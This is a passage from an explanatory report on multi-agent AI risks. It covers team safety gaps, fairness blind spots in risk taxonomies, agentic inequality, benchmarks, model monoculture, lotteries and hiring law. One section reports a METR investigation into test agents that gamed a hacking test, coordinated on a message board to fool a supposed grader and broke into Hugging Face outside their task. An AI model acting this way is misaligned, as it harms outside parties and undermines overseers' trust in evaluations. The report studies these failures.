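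This is suggestive, but another language model judged from the transcripts whether the agents had tested the program and noticed harm, and it could see the run's final results. That may have biased it toward finding neglect in runs that turned out badly. The explanation was also weaker for the news task, where these behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

The experiments with remedies provide stronger evidence, because the researchers changed how the teams worked. These were the average gains in the sepsis task over an ordinary team:

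| Change to the team | Additional sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 |
| Manager writes a safety document for everyone | 15 |
| One programmer becomes safety lead, with power to change any part | 26 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 |

Combining the document with a safety lead was the most reliable remedy in both software tasks. The safety lead seems to have worked by getting someone to test and repair the whole program. The document barely changed how often teams did this, and probably made them more cautious in the parts they built. Reviewing one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap in the sepsis task either.

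Each comparison used the same model alone and in a team, so the model's disposition can't explain the gap by itself. The agents tended to stay within their assigned tasks, which is usually sensible. A single agent's task included the safety of the whole program, but in a team, often no agent was assigned it. The gap could therefore arise without the agents teaching one another bad habits.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

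In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and wrote an account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR independently evaluates AI models.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Flaws in the test gave many of them impossible tasks, and some of these agents began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a place to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test was scored.

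Communication let the agents pool discoveries and divide the work. After one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, the share of agents on the message board taking part rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents near the end of their budgets passed their notes to successors, and some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but would inform the others. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

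The messages also spread the mistaken belief that a grader would read the agents' transcripts and disqualify answers obtained in an unintended way. The agents had drawn this conclusion from a published paper about the test, and agents on the board passed it on to newcomers. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the expected answers, which they had already worked out. Much of the later effort, including the attack, came from attempts to fool the supposed grader.

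The board did correct some errors. When one agent predicted that many of the test machines would soon restart, others saw that the prediction had failed and said so. The belief about the grader was harder to check, because an agent's run ended once it submitted an answer.

Both the agents' influence on one another and a shared disposition seem to have contributed. About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model, and many were trying to cheat before they found the board. Agents had set up another message board several hours earlier, which the agent that started the main board didn't know about. This points to a shared tendency. But the attack depended on discoveries that individual agents shared, and some agents cited others' behavior as a reason to join. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

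METR analyzed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 wanted to help the group. An agent could have several reasons. These figures are rough because METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts and had no time to check the classifications closely. Copies of that model had also taken part in the attack. There was no comparison group of agents with the same tasks but no way to communicate, so METR can't tell how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face on their own.

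Restraint also spread through the board, but rarely. In one case, an agent asked the others whether it should email a real researcher to request access to data. Another objected that this would be manipulation, and the first agent dropped the idea. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person to what was happening, and none did.

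## Do taxonomies of multi-agent risk count who is harmed?

Researchers who study multi-agent failures mostly ask what went wrong between the agents, and less often which people were harmed. Fairness research is largely about distributive harms, which depend on who bears the losses or receives the gains, not only on the totals. Hammond and colleagues also discuss these harms, but mostly outside the three failure modes they use to organize their report.

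### A nine-to-one deal

For Hammond and colleagues, an outcome counts as conflict only if some other outcome would be better for at least one agent and worse for none. Suppose two agents can divide $10 between their users, who get nothing if the agents don't agree:

| Outcome | First user | Second user | Total | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even deal | $5 | $5 | $10 | No |
| Lopsided deal | $9 | $1 | $10 | No |
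| Wasteful deal | $4 | $4 | $8 | Yes |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | $0 | Yes |

The definition treats the even and lopsided deals alike, because in both, neither user can gain without the other losing. The wasteful deal counts as conflict because $2 goes unclaimed, although it gives the second user four times as much as the lopsided deal does. Measuring the group's welfare might not distinguish the even deal from the lopsided one either. Hammond and colleagues use "welfare" to mean an aggregate of how far the agents achieve their goals, and a simple sum is $10 for both deals.

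This scoring could penalize an agent for protecting its user. If the second agent refuses $1, hoping for a better offer, and the talks break down, the outcome counts as conflict. A developer who trained agents only to avoid conflict might therefore teach the weaker ones to accept any offer.

Hammond and colleagues do mention principles for choosing among efficient deals, called bargaining solutions. The best known, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over what each would get without it. The even deal scores 5 × 5 = 25, the highest of any split of the $10, while the lopsided one scores 9 × 1 = 9. But if the first user could get $6 elsewhere, that user would get $8 and the other $2, so people with poorer alternatives still get less.

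Hammond and colleagues present these solutions as a way to stop agents from making incompatible demands, not as a test of whether a deal is fair. They treat inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes that some researchers have built into agents, the same way, recommending it because it has improved cooperation.

### Fairness as an implication

Some of the passages on risk factors touch on fairness. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents built on the same few models may share biases and security flaws, and that interaction between agents can amplify biases about sex or ethnicity that models learn from human data. They cite research on algorithmic monoculture and outcome homogenization in a passage on regulation, where they recommend keeping records of which datasets, models and products depend on one another.

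Hammond and colleagues give this question their fullest treatment near the end, in a section on ethics. One of its topics is agentic inequality. People with stronger agents, or more of them, might persuade, outbargain or exploit people with weaker ones. Hammond and colleagues add that some newer models do better when they use more computation on each request, so paying more may buy better results more directly than before.

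Another topic is unfairness that builds up across systems. When a benefit can't be divided, a system often can't treat two equally deserving people equally, so most fairness guarantees allow a little unfairness. Suppose four systems each award one grant to either Ann or Ben, who are equally deserving. If the systems decide separately, they might all choose Ann, but if they coordinate, they can give each person two grants. Hammond and colleagues call the way such guarantees combine "little-understood", although Dwork and Ilvento had worked out part of the answer in 2018.

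The section also covers accountability. When several agents contribute to a harm, it may be impossible to say which one caused it. Hammond and colleagues compare this to the diffusion of responsibility in groups of people. The person harmed could find that no company accepts the blame.

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that their mainly technical perspective is limited. But a developer who used only their failure modes and risk factors as a checklist would find few of these harms on it.

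### Which harms fit the categories

The table sorts some typical fairness harms by how well the failure modes and risk factors cover them.

| Harm | Example | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Costs to third parties | Customers pay more because pricing agents keep prices high | Captured if the cooperation counts as collusion |
| Systemic rejection | Three employers' programs separately reject the same applicant | Partly captured: shared models are a risk factor, but no failure mode applies |
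| Group disparity | A team of agents misjudges women more often than men | Partly captured: amplified bias comes up under a risk factor, but no failure mode applies |
| Exclusion of people without agents | A diner who phones finds that other people's assistants have reserved every table | Mostly missed |
| Unequal split | One user gets $9 and the other $1 | Missed |

Systemic rejection doesn't fit any failure mode because the three programs never needed to cooperate. But it meets Hammond and colleagues' condition for inclusion, since one system can't produce it alone. Ordinary bias in a single hiring program doesn't meet that condition.

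The restaurant example leaves out the phone caller because its payoffs cover only the two people with assistants. If the assistants agreed to divide all the tables between their users, both users might be satisfied, but the caller would still have no table. One could call this collusion only after deciding that the caller's interests count. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention a related open question from work by Idowu and colleagues, the "boundary problem" of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation.

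Even where the categories include a loss to outsiders, they don't show which outsiders it hurts most. Suppose colluding sellers add $20 a month to every household's heating bill. A household with a monthly income of $1,000 loses 2% of it, and one with $10,000 loses 0.2%. An estimate of the total overcharge would be the same if the richer households paid all of it.

### Other ways of sorting the risks

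*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorts them into 24 subdomains. It puts discrimination and unequal performance across groups in one domain, the unfair distribution of benefits in another, and multi-agent risks in a third, which covers safety failures. Its description of multi-agent risks mentions conflict, collusion and cascading failures, but not unequal effects on people.

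A risk can belong to more than one domain, so a user of the repository could file discrimination by a team of agents under both discrimination and multi-agent risks. But Slattery and colleagues found multi-agent risks in only 7% of existing frameworks, or about five, so very few could have connected the two. Slattery and colleagues also classify each risk by whether a person or an AI system caused it, with a residual category for unclear cases and for interactions between people and AI, but they have no separate category for several AI systems acting on one another.

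The account of causes from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, is closer to fairness research. Its *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists six failure modes, including monoculture collapse, in which agents built on the same or similar models fail on the same cases. It distinguishes this from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors. This distinction resembles the one between common-cause and cascading failures.

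In its example of monoculture collapse, five agents that share a base model all miss the same kind of fraud, and their agreement makes the transactions look legitimate. The same shared flaw could lead all five to flag an honest customer with unusual spending habits, and their agreement would then make the customer look guilty. The example covers only the missed fraud, so it presents monoculture as a loss of reliability rather than a harm to particular people. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* also emphasizes reliability, warning that copies of the same agent under different labels provide weak confirmation of one another's claims.

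*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for the Australian government, defines about three dozen failure modes, none of which is discrimination or a disparity between groups. Two of its risk factors concern distribution: agents may have unequal information or ability, and they may want a task to succeed but disagree about how to divide its value. It therefore treats inequality as a possible cause of failure but does not count an unequal division as a failure in itself. It is written for organizations and does not directly analyze dealings between two consumers' agents, such as the camera sale.

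A third approach sorts risks by scale. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, Bisconti and colleagues (2025) divide collective risks into micro, meso and macro levels, and trace instability to the connections among agents, the opacity of their reasoning and their diverging objectives. We can't tell from a failure's scale how its harm is distributed, because a macro-level failure could harm everyone slightly or a few people severely.

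The fairness taxonomy of Shelby and colleagues (2023) starts with the harm instead. Its categories are demeaning or stereotyped portrayals, the loss of resources or opportunities, worse service for some groups, damage to relations between people, and harm to society at large. An applicant rejected by three employers has lost an opportunity. That category is the same whether one program was responsible or three, and whether the three shared a flaw or passed an error from one to another, so it doesn't show which system needs repair.

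### What a weaker agent costs its user

Agentic inequality has received more attention since the 2025 report, partly from the same people. Lewis Hammond, its lead author, also worked with Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, who distinguish three dimensions:

- Availability is whether a person can get and use an agent at all, which depends on price, language and digital skills as well as on what is for sale.
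- Quality includes an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition. An aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service.
- Quantity is how many agents a person can run at once.

Sharp and colleagues argue that unequal access to AI agents differs from earlier digital divides because agents compete directly and because one person can delegate work to many of them. An old computer doesn't stop a tenant from writing a good letter, but the tenant may pay more rent if the landlord has a better negotiating agent. Each extra copy of an agent adds less, because very similar agents produce overlapping outputs. People with few alternatives are likely to rely on agents most, so poor quality or an interruption in service would hurt them more.

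Cheap agents could also help people who can't afford experts by comparing prices, filling in forms and claiming benefits for them. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which AI raised the productivity of less experienced workers, but caution that those workers were using AI as a tool. The result may not hold when agents run whole workflows with little human input.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reports early evidence that the weaker side predictably loses when unequal agents negotiate, citing experiments by Zhu and colleagues (2025), Imas and colleagues (2025), and Anthropic (2026). Such experiments can show that weaker agents get worse deals, but not how often poorer people use weaker agents against stronger ones. Measuring that would require data such as rates of agent use by income and region, which Sharp and colleagues propose collecting. They describe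 technologies such as automated negotiation as "largely unmeasured".

The same loss can look small or large depending on how it is measured. In the camera sale, where the buyer's limit is $300 and the seller's is $250, a price of $275 gives each a gain of $25. If a weaker agent lets the price rise to $285, the buyer pays less than 4% more but loses 40% of that gain. The buyer may never notice, because the price is still below $300 and the seller's limit is private.

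A $10 loss is also too small to take to court, although 50 such losses add up to $500. Sharp and colleagues note that existing law is poorly suited to disadvantages that accumulate without a single clear wrong. Proposed remedies include a basic agent for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials would do little for a customer who has to negotiate with one particular insurer. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* leaves open whether agentic inequality is worse than existing kinds. It also predicts that agents will help people against online platforms that now have great power over their users.

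### Does a list of causes need a list of victims?

One defense of the failure modes is that a taxonomy of causes need not list every victim. Investigators can classify plane crashes by engine failure or pilot error and count the casualties separately. Slattery and colleagues similarly classify risks once by cause and again by type of harm.

Excluding fairness from the definition of failure also avoids a moral dispute. Most people would agree that leaving $2 unclaimed is wasteful, but a nine-to-one split might be fair if the first user did nine-tenths of the work. Sharp and colleagues point out that societies already tolerate large differences in the legal and financial advice people can afford, and they don't try to say what distribution of agents would be fair.

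This defense works better for the seven risk factors than for the three failure modes. The risk factors are causes, but the failure modes determine which outcomes count as failures. A plane crash is obvious however investigators classify it, whereas a nine-to-one deal is a success by the definition, so a researcher who relies on that definition has no reason to look for the deal's cause. Assessing distribution separately would solve the problem if someone did it, but researchers may seldom measure what their taxonomies omit.

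### What current benchmarks score

Published benchmarks mostly bear out this worry. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, surveyed 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. They sorted them into ten categories of risk, none of which is fairness or discrimination. Their category for multi-agent risks, which they introduce with a reference to Hammond and colleagues, has nine benchmarks:

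| Benchmark | What it scores | Information about who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| PsySafe | Spread of dangerous behavior from agents with harmful personality traits | None |
| AgentLeak | Private data leaked through messages, memory and tools | None |
| MultiAgentFraudBench | Success of fraud by colluding agents | How widespread the fraud is |
| ColludeBench | Detection of secret collusion, and its cost to consumers | Consumers' total loss |
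| Colosseum | Collusion within teams that should cooperate | The colluders' advantage |
| MAGPIE | Leaks of private information, and manipulation | None |
| BAD-ACTS | Success of a compromised agent in getting others to do harm | None |
| SafeAgents | Success of attacks on different team designs | None |
| TAMAS | Resistance to attacks, combined with usefulness | None |

ColludeBench comes closest to measuring a distributive harm. Its designers report that consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they did pay, fell from 79.3 to zero when agents colluded. This measure separates consumers from sellers but treats all consumers as one group. As Li and colleagues describe them, none of the benchmarks compares results across social groups or checks whether the same user loses repeatedly.

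The pattern doesn't prove that taxonomies caused the gap. Benchmark designers may have left out distribution because they cared mainly about security, or because attacks are easier to score. Li and colleagues also excluded text-generation tests in which agents take no actions, such as BBQ, a well-known test of social bias. Researchers do measure bias in such tests, but testing one model's answers can't show what happens when agents bargain or work in teams.

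Some experiments outside these benchmarks record who fares worse. Madigan and colleagues compared errors for men and women in teams of models, and Paliskara and colleagues checked whether agents found appointments for urgent patients.

Many multi-agent tests could report how outcomes are distributed among users without new experiments. If each agent has its own user, the logs will often contain what every user received. The designers could publish the worst-off user's result beside the total, then swap the models between users and repeat the test. If whoever had the weaker model did worse both times, the designers would have measured how much that model disadvantaged its user.

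## What can auditors, firms and regulators do about a population of systems?

To find out whether the same people fail at every system, an auditor has to know which systems share suppliers and each person's outcome at each system. Companies often treat their suppliers as a trade secret, and records of these outcomes are private.

### Mapping shared suppliers

*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) publicly maps the datasets, models and applications connected to foundation models, linking each one to those needed to build it. By March 2023, the map had 356 links among 262 entries from 63 organizations. It showed that at least five organizations had trained models on the Pile, a text collection, so a flaw in the Pile could affect all of those models.

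Bommasani and colleagues, who made the map, compared this with car recalls. US regulators can trace a faulty batch of brakes to every car that contains it, and can trace a failure common to several makes of car back to a shared part. The researchers doubted that anyone could do the same for AI. For example, if someone had tampered with a popular image collection, there was no reliable way to warn everyone who had built on it.

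Much of the map is blank because developers don't disclose what they use. OpenAI withheld all details of GPT-4's training data, citing competition and safety. Every entry must cite a public source, which makes the map easier to trust but excludes anything a company will disclose only in private. A regulator could keep a confidential register instead, but outside researchers couldn't check it. The map also goes out of date quickly, since companies can announce many new products in a short time. In one week of March 2023, they announced more than a dozen that relied on GPT-4.

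Even a complete map would show only where shared failures might occur. In the earlier experiments with shared components, knowing that two systems used the same foundation model was not enough to predict how often they would fail the same people.

### Following one person across systems

US agencies can't follow applicants from one employer to another with the data they now collect. Employers with at least 100 workers file annual EEO-1 reports on the makeup of their workforce, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* points out that these contain only anonymous totals. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the reports, according to Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*. The agencies' powers cover discrimination by traits such as race, age and sex, but the people whom every employer rejects may have no such trait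 in common.

The hiring researchers recommend that auditors check each position separately, and that agencies monitor how many employers rely on the same vendor. They also suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, which already link one person's applications to different employers. If privacy concerns prevent even anonymous linking, agencies could look for signs of exclusion in surveys of unemployment and job searches. Surveys would be much less precise, because a recession also lengthens job searches.

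Finally, they recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU already requires of very large online platforms. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, and the researchers acknowledge that their findings may discourage other vendors from doing so.

A vendor could protect privacy by publishing only how many applicants it recommended for none of their applications. But this would miss people rejected through several vendors. To count them, a trusted body would have to match applicants across vendors, perhaps using scrambled identifiers, and the vendors would have to hand over results they consider confidential.

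### Tracing and testing agents

Evidence about an agent's behavior is often split between companies. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face had records of the attack, and OpenAI had separately noticed anomalies in its own test. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) notes that nobody could attribute the attack until the two investigations were connected. It calls for a protocol that would let a victim send evidence of an interaction to the responsible vendor, which would then find the run that caused it. Agents wouldn't have to reveal their operators to everyone they dealt with. But if someone runs a downloaded model on their own computers, there may be no vendor that can respond.

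*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) considers giving agents IDs. If an agent split a harmful task among several sub-agents, their IDs could link them to the agent that created them. But attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular users.

Tracing helps after an incident, while multi-agent evaluations could find problems before release. A developer could test its agent with copies of itself, with competitors' agents and with a partner that makes mistakes. But competitors may not want to share their agents' hidden instructions, and realistic test cases may contain users' private messages. A neutral evaluator could run the companies' agents together and keep each company's instructions private, but would have to repeat the tests whenever an agent changed. Agents are also difficult to monitor once they are in use. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) observes that a developer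 can read the logs of its own closed team of agents, but nobody has a central view of an open network.

### Training models to make different mistakes

Buying from different vendors may do little to reduce shared errors if the leading models make the same mistakes. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with only one dataset can deliberately train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person.

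If a training method misjudges someone with probability *q*, and each of *k* models learns from its own independent dataset, the chance that all of them misjudge that person is *q*ᵏ. When *q* is 10%, the chance that three firms all misjudge the person is 0.1% if they use three such models and 10% if they use copies of one model.

When the models share a dataset, the result depends on the source of the error. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order in which a model sees examples. If an error comes from those choices, retraining with new ones may remove it. Cohen and colleagues prove this for methods whose prediction about a person seldom changes when the dataset changes but the random choices stay the same. Let ρ be the highest probability of such a change between two datasets. If *q* is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ the dataset will be one for which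 the chance that all *k* models fail is at most

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

With *q* at 10%, ρ at 0.25% and three models, the limit is 1.6%, and it holds for at least 95% of datasets. Methods this stable need a lot of data, so training each model on a separate part of the data is usually more efficient.

Retraining can't make up for missing information. Suppose one qualified applicant in 500 has an unusual background, and three firms train their models on the same 1,000 people. The data have a 13.5% chance of including nobody with that background, in which case all three models may reject such applicants. With 3,000 people, the chance falls to 0.25%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in some cases nothing can replace this extra data. More records won't help, though, if they all come from employers that never considered such people. The researchers leave to future work the case of models that share pretrained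 components, as many products do.

### Lotteries and equally good models

Firms can also make their decisions less alike by adding randomness. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) starts from John Broome's theory of fairness. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has a 49% chance, always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting it, despite an almost equal claim. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims would give them nearly even chances. But if the figures were 99% and 1%, it would seem unfair for the second patient to win. The paper therefore also proposes a partial lottery, which randomizes only near the cutoff.

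For example, three employers might share a ranking of the same 200 applicants and each interview 50. Without a lottery, the same 150 people get no interview. In a partial lottery, each employer could interview the top 25 and draw the other 25 from the next 50 people on the list. If those 50 have equal chances, each has a 12.5% chance of getting no interview, and about 131 people would get none overall. The people ranked 26th to 50th would no longer be guaranteed an interview, and the bottom 125 would gain nothing. The employers would have to hold separate draws, because if their vendor held one draw and reused the result, 150 people would again get no interview.

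In simulations, Jain and colleagues found that lotteries could reduce systemic exclusion by more than 20% when there were at least three decision-makers, while the expected quality of the people selected fell by about 2%. They also tested lotteries on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. In one version, they trained 11 models on different samples of the data. People whom every model selected got a place, and people whom only some selected entered a lottery weighted by the number of models that chose them. For one type of model, the lottery allocated 32% of the places, but the share of places that went to the intended people fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

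Employers bear these small losses while applicants get most of the benefit, so firms may not adopt lotteries voluntarily. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice, where each defendant is entitled to a judgment on the facts of the case rather than a comparison with other defendants.

A firm might instead choose among the many models that are equally accurate but disagree about individuals. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that this may not spread opportunities as widely as it seems. If 40 patients are equally suited to 20 places, any 20 of them would be an equally good choice. But a hospital can train only some of the possible models, and if it always takes the 20 highest scores, the same patients may miss out under every model it trains. Averaging the models into an ensemble wouldn't help a patient who gets a low score from all of them, but a lottery among all the qualified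 patients would give that patient a chance.

### When hospitals need variety and when they need a standard

Making systems different from one another protects against shared flaws but can make it harder for them to work together. One example is a group of AI agents that triage emergency patients, deciding how urgently each patient needs care and which hospital should take them.

Variety among agents helps them detect dangerous conditions, because the hospital's agent may catch a heart attack that the ambulance's agent missed. But it also causes more false alarms. Suppose each agent wrongly flags 20% of patients without heart attacks, and the hospital responds to either warning. If both agents make the same errors, the hospital treats 20% of those patients as urgent. If their errors are independent, it treats 36% as urgent. In a crowded emergency department, that could delay treatment for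 people who need it more.

Agents need a common standard for the conclusions they pass to each other. If "level 2" means a doctor within ten minutes at one hospital and within an hour at another, a patient who transfers between them could wait too long even if both agents judged her condition correctly. This is the same kind of failure as the blocked ambulance in the driving simulation. The hospitals can prevent it by adopting one scale, while still using different models to assess patients.

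The agents need current information about beds to choose a hospital. If ten ambulances head for a hospital with three free beds, seven patients will have to go elsewhere. Using different models may not prevent this, because any sensible model might choose the nearest hospital with space. Different models crowded onto the same freight carrier in much the same way. A shared booking system would show the fourth ambulance that the beds were taken.

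Hospitals could therefore use different models for diagnosis but share an urgency scale and a booking system. The shared parts would create new common causes of failure. If the standard form had no place for symptoms that are more common in women, every hospital relying on it would lose that information, whichever model it used. A failure in the booking system would affect every ambulance. Someone would need to be responsible for testing the whole arrangement, as the safety lead was in the experiments with teams of agents.

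### What the law covers

Most of the relevant employment law applies to one employer or one tool at a time. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires an annual independent audit of automated tools that play a dominant role in hiring or promotion decisions. The audit compares selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must publish a summary and tell candidates that such a tool is being used.

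The New York State Comptroller found in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law was ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

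Better enforcement would still leave a gap in what the audits measure. The city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* notes that the official example seems to combine all of it. Combining data this way hid the racial disparities at pymetrics. The audits also don't count the people whom several employers rejected. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* mentions a more drastic proposal, to make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a sector. Such a ban could break up a monopoly but make little difference to applicants if the competing algorithms made similar mistakes.

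The US federal government has retreated from enforcing disparate-impact law, which can make an employer liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even without intending to discriminate. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes a 2025 executive order that directed agencies to give such cases low priority, after which the EEOC's chair said the agency would stop pursuing them. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the Justice Department challenged the constitutionality of the EEOC's longstanding interpretation of the law in June 2026.

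The statute hasn't changed, and the National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. States can also pass their own laws. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use it. But a rejected applicant who sues still has to show a pattern across a group, and usually knows about only one rejection.

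The EU's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk, which places extra duties on the companies that make and use them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but according to Leaseurope, an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI built into products.

Financial regulators pay more attention to shared suppliers. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned that firms' reliance on a few AI providers could create risks for the whole system, and that widespread use of similar models could make markets move together. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and lets supervisors directly oversee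 the suppliers they consider critical.

A similar register for hiring would show how many employers could be affected if one vendor's service failed. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* reports that by May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used one vendor, HireVue. A register of contracts does not include decisions about people, however. A bank supervisor might learn from one that 20 lenders use the same credit model, but would need the lenders' decisions to find out whether they all reject the same borrowers.
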